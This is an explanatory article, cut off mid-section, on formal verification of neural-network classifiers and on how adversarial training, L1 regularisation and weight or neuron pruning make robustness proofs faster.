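# Adversarial training and pruning before formal verification of neural networks

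## What does a verifier prove about a network, and why is it slow?

Formally verifying a neural network means using a computer program to prove that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Testing, by contrast, checks only the inputs that someone tries. For image classifiers, the condition is usually robustness, which means that no small change to an image changes the label the network gives it. Programs that can settle this exactly for more than toy networks date from about 2017, but they often run for hours on a network trained in the ordinary way without reaching an answer.

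Much research tries to make verifiers faster. In other work, researchers change the network before verification by training it on adversarial inputs, penalising large weights, and pruning weights or neurons it can do without. Why these changes should shorten a proof depends on what the verifier computes.

### Robustness at one input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The most common measure of "slightly" is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single input value. The perturbation radius, written ε, caps that change. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, every pixel may move up or down by at most 0.1, independently of its neighbours. The allowed inputs x′ around an image x therefore fill a box:

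Adv(x) = { x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j }

For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, the box has 784 dimensions.

A network is locally robust at x if it gives every point of the box the same label as x. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition, which applies to one image at a time. Verifying 10,000 test images therefore takes 10,000 separate proofs, which guarantee nothing about any other image. *Reluplex* also defines a global version that compares every pair of nearby inputs. This version requires two copies of the network in one problem, and Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks.

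A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the largest. For an image whose correct class is y, the quantity of interest is the margin between the logit of y and that of a rival class k:

minimise f_y(x′) − f_k(x′) over all x′ in Adv(x)

If the smallest margin is positive for every rival, the network is robust at x. If it is negative for some rival, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) state the problem in this form in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show that other conditions on the output, including combinations with "and" and "or", reduce to the same question once a few extra layers turn the network's output into a single number. Because only the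 sign of the minimum matters, a verifier can stop as soon as it has a lower bound above zero.

### The ReLU as four inequalities

Without activation functions, the margin would be a linear function over a box, and a solver could find its minimum in polynomial time with a linear program. The activation functions in the hidden neurons make the problem harder. Each hidden neuron computes z, a weighted sum of the values in the layer below plus a constant, and applies an activation function to it. In most networks that researchers verify, this function is the ReLU, h = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

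A verifier can write the ReLU exactly with linear inequalities and one yes-or-no variable. Suppose it knows that z lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l below zero and u above. It introduces a variable a that may only be 0 or 1, and requires:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- h ≤ u·a

When a = 1, the third line becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then means z cannot be negative. When a = 0, the fourth line becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z means z cannot be positive. The remaining inequality in each case excludes nothing, because l and u are true bounds. Encoding every neuron this way turns the whole network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be integers. Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake built their exact verifier on this encoding. Xiao and colleagues chose that verifier for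 their experiments because it was open source and the fastest they knew of.

Some ReLUs need no binary variable. If l ≥ 0, z is never negative inside the box, so the neuron computes h = z. If u ≤ 0, h = 0 throughout the box, and the neuron can be removed from the problem. In both cases the ReLU is stable, and a linear equation describes it completely. A ReLU is unstable if l < 0 < u, and the verifier has to consider two cases only for unstable ReLUs. Xiao and colleagues say that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

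Whether a neuron is stable depends on the image and the radius ε. A larger ε can only widen the range of z, so ReLUs that are stable at 0.01 may be unstable at 0.1. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, add that a neuron that is unstable over the whole box may still be stable over part of it, and verifiers that divide the problem use this.

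### Interval arithmetic and a worked example

The bounds l and u have to come from somewhere, and the cheapest source is interval arithmetic. It works through the network one layer at a time. To find the largest value a weighted sum could take, it combines each positive weight with the upper bound of the incoming value and each negative weight with the lower bound:

u = Σ w⁺·u_prev + Σ w⁻·l_prev + b

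Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative weights and b is the neuron's constant. Swapping u_prev and l_prev gives l. The calculation is fast, but it treats the incoming values as independent, so it allows combinations of extremes that no single input could produce. This makes the bounds too loose, and they get looser in deeper layers. In the third layer of their MNIST networks, Xiao and colleagues found that plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs by 128.5%. Verifiers can get tighter bounds by solving a linear program for each neuron, but this takes longer.

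A network with one input and two hidden neurons is small enough to verify by hand. The input z₀ lies in [0, 1], and the neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(2·z₀ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(z₀ + 1)

The claim is that h₂ − h₁, which serves as the margin, stays above 0. The weighted sum for h₁ ranges over [−1, 1], so its ReLU is unstable. The weighted sum for h₂ ranges over [1, 2], so its ReLU is stable and h₂ = z₀ + 1.

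Interval arithmetic puts h₁ in [0, 1] and h₂ in [1, 2], so the difference h₂ − h₁ lies in [1 − 1, 2 − 0] = [0, 2]. A lower bound of 0 does not prove that the difference is above 0, so the attempt fails even though the claim is true. The bound is loose because it pairs the smallest h₂, which occurs at z₀ = 0, with the largest h₁, which occurs at z₀ = 1.

Splitting h₁ into its two cases removes the conflict. When 2·z₀ − 1 ≤ 0, z₀ is at most 0.5 and h₁ is zero, so the difference is z₀ + 1, whose minimum is 1. When 2·z₀ − 1 ≥ 0, z₀ is at least 0.5 and the difference is (z₀ + 1) − (2·z₀ − 1) = 2 − z₀, whose minimum over [0.5, 1] is also 1. The two cases cover every allowed input, so the true minimum is 1 and the claim holds.

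Here a better bound would have made the split unnecessary. If the variable a may take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only the two endpoints, the four inequalities reduce to h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These three lines enclose a triangle on a plot of h against z, hence the name triangle relaxation. Rüdiger Ehlers introduced it in 2017 with a verifier called Planet. For h₁, with l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line gives h₁ ≤ (2·z₀ − 1 + 1)/2 = z₀. The difference is therefore at least (z₀ + 1) − z₀ = 1, which proves the claim without splitting into cases.

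The triangle relaxation is not always enough to prove a true claim. For example, if we add a neuron h₃ = ReLU(4·z₀ − 2), we may want to prove that h₃ − h₁ + 0.25 stays above 0. Since h₃ is always twice h₁, the expression equals h₁ + 0.25, which is at least 0.25. But the relaxation treats the neurons separately, so at z₀ = 0.5 it permits h₃ = 0 together with h₁ = 0.5, which gives −0.25. The proof therefore needs a split. The inputs to both ReLUs change sign at z₀ = 0.5, so splitting there fixes whether each neuron is active or inactive on each side. Below that point the expression is 0.25, and above it the expression is 2·z₀ − 0.75, which is at least 0.25. Splitting some neurons also fixes others in real runs, on a larger scale. Katz and colleagues often found that, after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds had made all the others stable.

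### Branch and bound

Exact verifiers organize this bounding and splitting into a search called branch and bound. In Bunel and colleagues' version, the verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first holds only the original problem. It takes a subproblem from the list, splits it, and computes a lower bound on the margin in each part. It discards any part whose lower bound is above zero, because that part cannot contain a counterexample, and adds the others to the list. The verifier also tries concrete inputs, and if one gives a negative margin, that input is a counterexample and the search ends. If the list becomes empty, the network is robust at that image.

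Splitting doesn't change the answer, because the original problem is logically equivalent to "case one or case two", as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) puts it. A counterexample therefore exists if and only if one of the cases has one. The neuron is stable in each case, so an exact linear function replaces the loose relaxation, as *PREMAP* (2024) describes. Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, each subproblem is an ordinary linear program with no looseness left, so the method always reaches an answer given enough time.

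A verifier can also split the input box, for instance by cutting one pixel's range in half. Bunel and colleagues found this very effective for problems with few inputs but inadequate for large networks with many inputs. For image classifiers, they developed a rule for choosing which ReLU to split next, based on an estimate of how much each split would raise the lower bound.

How the verifier computes its bounds matters as much as how it splits. Solving a linear program for every neuron takes too long on larger networks, according to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* by Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024). Most current verifiers instead use bounds that are faster to compute and pass them from layer to layer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports that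 the best tools in that year's round of the field's annual competition did this on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search. Faster bounds let the verifier examine many more subproblems per second, but it still needs to split.

### How bad it can get

Each split can double the number of cases. A network with n unstable ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 10⁹⁰ for n = 300. Katz and colleagues tested their tool on networks with 300 ReLUs, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu, and it needed far fewer splits than that. For one safety property, it proved 41 networks correct with about 1.5 million splits in total, or some 37,000 per network. Even so, the 41 proofs took 394,517 seconds, more than four and a half days, and the tool ran out of time on four other networks for the same property.

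Their robustness tests show how the radius affects the running time. At one of five test points on one of these networks, a proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 for 0.05, 4,344 for 0.075 and 14,560 for 0.1. A tenfold increase in the radius made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. The network had only five inputs, and Xiao and colleagues describe verifying even a small MNIST network with the same tool as computationally infeasible.

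A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on inputs and outputs is NP-complete. An algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time would therefore make it possible to solve many other problems in polynomial time, which nobody has managed to do. To show hardness, they translated formulas of propositional logic into networks, with small groups of ReLUs acting as "and", "or" and "not", so that a suitable input exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

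The result stands, but the original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired. One concerned the part of the network that was meant to force inputs to behave like true and false. It accepted values in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which on the interval from 0 to 1 is zero only at the two endpoints. The other gap was in the argument that a solution is quick to check. Katz and colleagues took the input itself as the evidence, but nothing in their proof limited how many digits that input might need. Sälzer and Lange used the list of active and inactive ReLUs instead. Once that list is fixed, what remains is a linear program.

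Their repair has a corollary directly relevant to pruning: if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes only polynomial time, however many inputs and weights the network has. Only unstable ReLUs count toward this limit, because a stable ReLU is just a linear equation. Making a network shallow does not help in the worst case. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), a later version of their paper, shows that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output, and also for networks whose weights and constants take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

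Worst-case hardness doesn't determine how hard a particular trained network is to verify, and networks of similar size differ a good deal. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a classifier for CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, had significantly more unstable ReLUs than classifiers of similar depth for handwritten digits and traffic signs, and that each split brought only a small local improvement. Such differences leave room for training and pruning to make a network easier to verify.

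### Outcomes and accuracies

A verifier run on one image either proves the image robust, finds a counterexample, or reaches its time limit and leaves the image undecided. The 2026 competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking its counterexample. In a trial that supplied one of the competition's sets of benchmark networks, a leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems and still timed out on 2,994.

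An exact verifier, often called complete, would eventually settle every image. An incomplete verifier only computes a relaxation such as the triangle. If the resulting lower bound is positive, the proof is as valid as an exact verifier's. If it is negative, the image may have a counterexample or the bound may be too loose, as the interval arithmetic bound was in the example above, and running the verifier longer does not settle which. Some authors, including Xiao and colleagues, call incomplete methods "certification" and reserve "verification" for exact ones.

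Over a whole test set, these outcomes lead to three measures of robustness, all of them different from ordinary test accuracy on unaltered images:

- True adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. It is usually unknown.
- Attack accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly when a particular attack searches the box for a mistake. The attack may miss some, so this is an upper bound on the true figure.
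- Provable accuracy is the share that the verifier proves robust within the time limit. Undecided inputs count as failures, so this is a lower bound. Some papers call it verified or certified accuracy.

For one of Xiao and colleagues' MNIST networks, at ε = 0.1, attack accuracy was 95.12% and provable accuracy was 91.58% with 120 seconds allowed per image. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. A network can have high true robust accuracy but low provable accuracy if proofs are too slow to finish within the time limit. A training method can therefore raise provable accuracy either by making the network more robust or by making the proofs finish sooner, and provable accuracy alone doesn't show which happened.

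Papers also report solve time, which is how long the verifier spends on the optimisation problem after building it. For the smaller MNIST networks of Xiao and colleagues, building the problem took another 4 to 10 seconds per image. When solving takes only a second or two, building takes most of the total time, so a large speed-up in solving shortens the whole run by a much smaller proportion.

### Changing the network before the proof

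Adversarial training is the usual starting point. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average loss L, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst input in each image's box instead:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over x′ in Adv(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method this min-max form. Finding the exact inner maximum would be as hard as verification, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a point in the box and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any pixel that has left its allowed range, and repeats. Training then updates the weights on the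 altered image as usual. Madry and colleagues justify the update with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth function and a true maximum, but a ReLU network has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The support for the method is therefore largely experimental, and comes from runs in which the adversarial loss fell consistently.

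PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because it may miss a worse input, whereas a proof requires an upper bound. A verifier may therefore fail to prove that an adversarially trained network is robust, even if it is robust on nearly every test image, because the training objective does not directly limit the number of unstable ReLUs. Certified training addresses this by minimising a computed upper bound, or by combining such a bound with adversarial training.

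L1 regularisation adds a penalty, λ·Σ|w|, to the loss, where λ is a constant and Σ|w| is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty pulls on small weights as strongly as on large ones, so any weight that does little for accuracy ends up at or near zero. Xiao and colleagues set λ to 0.00002 for MNIST, the largest value that did not lower test accuracy. Weights at zero make the linear constraints in the verifier's problem smaller. The penalty also narrows the ranges of neurons in the first hidden layer, because the width u − l in the interval formula above equals 2ε times the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's weights. A narrower range is less likely to include zero.

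Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero during or after training, usually choosing them by magnitude. Xiao and colleagues, for example, removed all weights with magnitude below 0.001. Weight pruning keeps every neuron, and therefore every ReLU, so it can reduce the number of cases only indirectly, by narrowing the ranges.

Neuron pruning removes whole neurons, or whole channels in a convolutional network, together with all their connections. Removing an unstable ReLU eliminates its binary variable and halves the worst-case number of cases. It also reduces what the network can compute more than deleting a single weight does, and pruning too many neurons lowers accuracy. Another option is to keep the neurons and train them to be stable, as Xiao and colleagues did by adding a term to the loss. After any of these changes, the verifier's proofs hold only for the altered network.

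## What do adversarial training, L1 regularisation and small-weight pruning each contribute?

Xiao and colleagues added these techniques one after another to a small MNIST classifier and ran the same exact verifier after each addition. Provable accuracy rose from 19% to almost 92%, with the largest increase when they added L1 regularisation, while accuracy under attack stayed near 95%.

### The experiment

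The classifier is a convolutional network. It applies small grids of weights, called filters, at regular positions across the image, with one neuron per filter and position. It has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons and then the ten outputs. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, counted 4,804 ReLUs in a network of this design.

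Each of the four versions keeps the techniques of the versions before it:

1. Adversarial training: 70 passes over the training images with PGD. The attack's radius grew from 0.01 to 0.1 during the first half of training and then stayed at 0.1.
2. L1 regularisation: the same training plus the L1 penalty, with λ = 0.00002.
3. Small-weight pruning: every weight with magnitude below 0.001 becomes zero.
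4. ReLU pruning: if a ReLU is active on fewer than 10% of the training images, the constant zero replaces it. If it is inactive on fewer than 10%, the identity function replaces it, so the neuron passes on its input unchanged.

The published code, *Code for Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2019), prunes the network in a separate script after training, so versions 2, 3 and 4 are probably the same trained network with progressively more pruned.

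The verifier, the mixed-integer one by Tjeng and colleagues, used linear programs to bound the neurons. It then passed each problem to Gurobi, a commercial branch-and-bound solver running on eight processor cores.

The first row of the results is not directly comparable with the others. Verifying the first network took so long that Xiao and colleagues checked only 100 images, with a limit of 3,600 seconds each. For the other three networks, they checked all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 120 seconds each. The counts of unstable ReLUs and the times are averages per image.

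| Techniques | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Provable accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Solve time (s) | Build time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (100 images, 3,600 s) | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,517.9 | 2,970.43 | 650.93 |
| + L1 regularisation | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505.3 | 21.99 | 79.13 |
| + small-weight pruning | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 502.7 | 11.71 | 19.30 |
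| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278.2 | 6.43 | 9.61 |

Test accuracy fell by less than a quarter of a percentage point across the four versions, and accuracy under attack changed by about a third of a point. The networks resisted the attack about equally well, so nearly all of the gain in provable accuracy came from more proofs finishing in time.

An image that times out enters the average solve time at the time limit, so the fall from 2,970 to 22 seconds does not mean that proofs became 135 times faster. With a limit of 120 seconds, the first network's average could not have exceeded 120, and the ratio would have been at most 5.5. The first network was still clearly harder to verify, because it had thirty times as long per image and gave far fewer proofs. The gap between 19% and 82% is also much larger than the sampling error on 100 images.

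### The L1 term inside adversarial training

Adversarial training already pushes a network towards sparse weights, and a linear classifier shows why. Suppose it separates two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, by the sign of w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is correct. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε does the most damage by moving every pixel the full distance in the direction that lowers the margin. For pixel j this costs ε|wⱼ|, so the worst-case margin is

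y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For an image of the class y = 1, this is w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁. The formula is exact, so verifying a linear classifier takes one subtraction.

Adversarial training minimises the average loss at this worst-case margin. With the logistic loss, the usual choice for two classes, the objective is

average of log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

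Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived an objective of this kind in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and compared it with L1 regularisation. Both contain ‖w‖₁, but L1 regularisation adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss as a separate term, whereas adversarial training includes ε‖w‖₁ in the loss function's argument.

The difference shows in which weights end up at zero. Let g be the slope of the loss at an image. It is close to 1 if the classifier gets the image badly wrong under attack, and close to 0 if it gets the image right by a wide margin. Taking the derivative with respect to wⱼ shows that adversarial training leaves the weight at zero when

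|average of g·y·xⱼ| ≤ ε · (average of g)

The left side measures how well pixel j separates the classes, emphasising hard images most. If a pixel separates them by less than ε, an attacker can cancel its contribution, and its best weight is zero. The simplest case is a pixel that is blank in every training image. Ordinary training leaves its weight at the random starting value, but adversarial training drives it to zero.

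With L1 regularisation and ordinary training, the condition is

|average of g·y·xⱼ| ≤ λ

The right side is now a constant. As training succeeds and more images have wide margins, g shrinks, so the pull of adversarial training on each weight, ε times the average of g, weakens. The pull of the L1 penalty stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues call L1 regularisation more "worst case" than adversarial training because its penalty remains once the margins are good. Xiao and colleagues describe the two as equivalent for linear networks, but although both methods penalise the same quantity, the strength of the penalty differs.

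The gap widens with more classes and more layers. Putting an L1 penalty on the weights of ten outputs amounts to assuming that an attacker can damage all ten at once, although a single perturbation rarely lines up with the weights of every class. In a deep network the penalty overstates the possible damage even more. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks successfully on adversarial inputs with ε = 0.25. An L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that ε, was already too strong and left the error on the training images above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no regularisation benefit. Xiao and colleagues used a coefficient 125 times smaller than 0.0025, on a different architecture, and it greatly improved verification, so a penalty too weak to improve a classifier's accuracy can apparently still help verification.

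For linear models, *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) relates adversarial training to the square-root Lasso, an established way of fitting sparse models. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) proves that adversarial training of linear models can recover which weights are truly zero, but only if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number n of training examples grows. This guarantee does not cover robustness experiments, which fix ε in advance, at 0.1 for instance, whatever the size of the training set.

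For deep networks, the evidence comes from inspecting trained weights. The adversarially trained MNIST network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β) for one pixel x, with constants α and β, so it acts as a threshold on brightness. This also helps a verifier, because the neuron is unstable only if the pixel lies within ε of the threshold β/α, and most MNIST pixels are close to either 0 or 1.

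### Why proofs stay slow after adversarial training

The network with adversarial training alone had 1,518 unstable ReLUs on an average image, almost a third of the total. The verifier could prove robustness for fewer than one image in five within an hour per image.

The ranges of the first-layer neurons help to explain this. Each range extends ε‖w‖₁ to either side of w·x + b, so the ReLU is unstable exactly when

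|w·x + b| < ε‖w‖₁

Adversarial training acts on the network's output margin. That margin can stay positive while hundreds of neurons switch on and off, as long as their effects are small or cancel out. The verifier still has to rule out every combination of on and off neurons that could make the margin negative.

The problem is worse because the penalty fades. By the end of training, this network classified 95% of test images correctly under attack, so on most images the loss was probably small and put little pressure on the weights. Gradient steps also rarely leave a weight at exactly zero. A weight of 0.0003 has almost no influence on the network's output, but the solver still has to include it in every calculation.

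### L1 regularisation: fewer cases and smaller constraints

Adding the L1 penalty cut the number of unstable ReLUs by two thirds, from 1,518 to 505. The penalty applies to every layer and does not fade, so it directly reduces each neuron's ‖w‖₁ and therefore the right side of the inequality above.

Shrinking a neuron's weights does not by itself make its ReLU stable. If w and b both halve, both sides of the inequality halve and the ReLU is as unstable as before. Doubling the next layer's weights on that neuron then restores the network's original function. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scaling method that lowers the L1 norm of a finished network without changing its function, but this kind of rescaling cannot make a neuron stable. The L1 penalty creates stable ReLUs when it removes weights that widen a neuron's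 range without moving its typical input away from zero. In the extreme case, it removes all of a neuron's incoming weights, leaving the constant b as its input.

Experiments without adversarial training support part of this account. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained fully connected classifiers on MNIST and two sets of colour photographs, with and without an L1 penalty, using five random initialisations per setting. They then looked for neurons that are stable over every possible image, with each pixel free to take any value from 0 to 1. This is much stricter than requiring stability in a small box around one image, and a neuron that passes is stable in every such box. Without the penalty, they could remove almost no neurons. With a penalty that left accuracy on MNIST unchanged, they could remove about 20% of the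 neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large networks without changing the output for any input. They did not measure how long robustness proofs took, so their result supports only the first half of the explanation, that L1 regularisation leads to stable ReLUs.

Tjeng and colleagues provide evidence that having more stable ReLUs makes proofs faster. They verified two networks with 4,804 ReLUs each at ε = 0.1. The network from certified training had 121 unstable ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds on average, including the time to build the problem. The adversarially trained network had 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds. A larger network with 48,064 ReLUs, only 312 of them unstable, took 46 seconds. Verification time followed the number of unstable ReLUs much more closely than the total number.

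The number of unstable ReLUs does not perfectly predict verification time. A network with a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds, longer than the other three. The verifier could not rule out any wrong classes in advance from the bounds alone in that network, whereas it ruled out between three and seven on an average image in the others. Xiao and colleagues also found that some problems with few unstable ReLUs took a long time.

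L1 regularisation also narrows the ranges of the ReLUs that remain unstable, which tightens their triangle relaxation, so the verifier may settle a case without splitting it again. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) treats the tightness of the relaxation and the number of binary variables as separate influences on the search, and proposes a different training penalty for each. L1 regularisation also leaves many weights near zero, which pruning then sets to exactly zero.

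### Small-weight pruning: the same cases, solved faster

Setting weights below 0.001 to zero cut the average solve time from 22.0 to 11.7 seconds and raised provable accuracy by seven points. The number of unstable ReLUs barely changed, falling from 505 to 503, so the verifier still had almost as many possible cases to consider.

The gain comes from smaller constraints in the linear programs solved during the search. Removing one weight from a convolutional layer shrinks many constraints, because the network uses the same filter at many positions. In this network, a single second-layer weight appears in the constraints of up to 49 neurons. The build times are consistent with this explanation. Building the problem requires many linear programs but no splitting, and small-weight pruning cut the average build time from 79 to 19 seconds, a larger proportional reduction than in solving time.

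Tjeng and colleagues had noticed this effect earlier in the 500-ReLU network, which came from certified training and had many weights close to zero. They expected pruning to help by making the problem smaller and by removing the mixture of very large and very small coefficients that causes numerical trouble in solvers. They set the smallest 80% of the weights in the hidden layer and the smallest 25% in the output layer to zero, without retraining. Average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds per image, and the share of timeouts fell from 16.5% to 3.2%. Provable accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.7%, while the error on unaltered test images rose by only 0.04 percentage points. With 90% of the hidden layer's weights at zero, the average time was 22 seconds, but the test error had begun to rise.

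Tjeng and colleagues also scaled up the surviving weights so that each layer's sum of absolute weights stayed the same. This keeps the average width of the hidden neurons' ranges roughly constant, so narrower ranges probably do not explain the speed-up. But they did not report how many ReLUs were unstable after pruning, so Xiao and colleagues' figures are clearer evidence that sparsity helps even when the number of cases stays the same.

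Sparser problems also speed up the search for counterexamples. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) used a solver to search for adversarial inputs on a pruned copy of a network instead of the network itself. For most instances, this found an adversarial input to the original network sooner, at every pruning rate, even when the copy's accuracy was close to random guessing. The pruned copy can be used this way because a counterexample can be checked by running the original network on it.

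The location of the zeros can matter as much as their number. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) studied networks whose activations and nonzero weights take only two values. A common way of making these networks sparse left the convolutional layers much denser than the fully connected ones, and verification stayed slow even though the network was sparse overall. Networks trained with a method that spread the zeros more evenly were 100 to 100,000 times faster to verify. Xiao and colleagues used one threshold for all layers and did not report how many weights it removed from each, so it is unclear from their results whether a more even distribution would have helped.

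ReLU pruning, the last step, cut the number of unstable ReLUs from 503 to 278 and the solve time from 11.7 to 6.4 seconds, a fall of 45% in both. The 10% rule does not use ranges. It works because a ReLU active on, say, 5% of the training images can still be unstable in the boxes around many others, and replacing it with zero removes those cases. This pruning changes the network's function, unlike the compression by Serra and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues chose the threshold after checking that accuracy held up.

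### One order of steps and no ordinary baseline

The gains in the table depend on the order in which Xiao and colleagues added the techniques. They pruned small weights after L1 regularisation had already pushed many weights below the threshold. Pruning small weights directly from the first network might have removed far fewer weights and helped much less, or it might have helped more, since adversarial training alone produces some near-zero weights. Testing every combination of L1 regularisation, small-weight pruning and ReLU pruning would take eight adversarially trained versions, and Xiao and colleagues report four.

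The order of the steps also affects how large each gain can look. Provable accuracy cannot exceed attack accuracy on the same images, so the later steps had less room to improve it. Before small-weight pruning, provable accuracy was 13 points below attack accuracy. Pruning closed seven of those points, which is more than half of the remaining gap but far less than the 63-point gain that came with L1 regularisation.

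The experiment does not measure the contribution of adversarial training, because every version uses it, and no version combines sparse weights with ordinary training. An example from Tjeng and colleagues cannot separate the effects of adversarial training and L1 regularisation either. They conclude that adversarial training alone is enough to make many more ReLUs stable, and they cite a fully connected network with 400 ReLUs, of which only 55 were unstable on an average image. But according to the training details in their appendix, that network also had an L1 penalty on its first layer, as did their adversarially trained convolutional network.

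The effect of sparse weights without adversarial training is clearer for robustness than for speed. After inspecting their robust MNIST network, Madry and his co-authors tried to build its features into a network by hand, including the thresholding filters with one weight each, and trained it without adversarial inputs. A simple PGD attack then fooled the network on every test image. *VNN* (2023) raises a similar objection to pruning by magnitude, which makes a network sparse without accounting for robustness. Such a network might be quick to verify, but the verifier would mostly return counterexamples. Adversarial training makes the network robust so that there is a true property to prove, and the sparsity techniques shorten the proof enough for the verifier to finish.

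Xiao and colleagues report the step-by-step comparison only for MNIST at ε = 0.1, and they mention no repeated training runs. The first and second networks come from separate runs, so chance could explain some of the difference between them, but it is unlikely to explain a threefold drop in unstable ReLUs. The same techniques achieved much less on harder problems. For CIFAR images at ε = 8/255, a network trained with all four techniques had 666 unstable ReLUs on an average image. Its accuracy under attack was 31.28%, and the verifier could prove only 7.09% of the images robust.

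## Does it matter whether weights or whole neurons are removed?

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) compared weight pruning and neuron pruning directly in *Verification of Neural Networks*. They pruned identical networks by one method or the other, then ran three verifiers on the pruned networks. The exact verifiers solved far more problems after neuron pruning, but neuron pruning also reduced accuracy more. Xiao and colleagues' results do not allow a direct comparison because they pruned small weights and then ReLUs on the same network.

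### The two pruning procedures

The networks are fully connected classifiers with three hidden layers. The smaller one has 64, 32 and 16 hidden neurons, 112 in total, and the larger one has twice as many in each layer. Guidotti and colleagues trained them without adversarial inputs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing and is harder to classify than MNIST.

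Each hidden neuron has a batch normalisation step between its weighted sum s and its ReLU:

z = γ(s − μ)/√(σ + c) + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and variance of s, estimated during training, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β. The scale γ controls how much the neuron responds to its input. If γ is zero, z always equals β, so the neuron contributes only a constant.

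Neuron pruning uses these scales:

1. Train the network with an extra penalty, λ·Σ|γ|. This is L1 regularisation applied to the scales instead of the weights, so it pushes whole neurons towards having no influence.
2. Sort the scales and set a threshold so that the chosen share of neurons falls below it.
3. Remove those neurons with all their connections.
4. Fine-tune the network, which means training it again to recover lost accuracy.

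For weight pruning, Guidotti and colleagues trained the network as usual, set a chosen share of the weights to zero, starting with the smallest, and then fine-tuned the network. This removes a neuron only if it loses all its connections.

Some verifiers do not accept batch normalisation, so the last step folds it into the preceding weights. Once training is over, batch normalisation is a linear function, and a neuron with weights w and constant b computes exactly the same values with

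w′ = γw/√(σ + c) and b′ = γ(b − μ)/√(σ + c) + β

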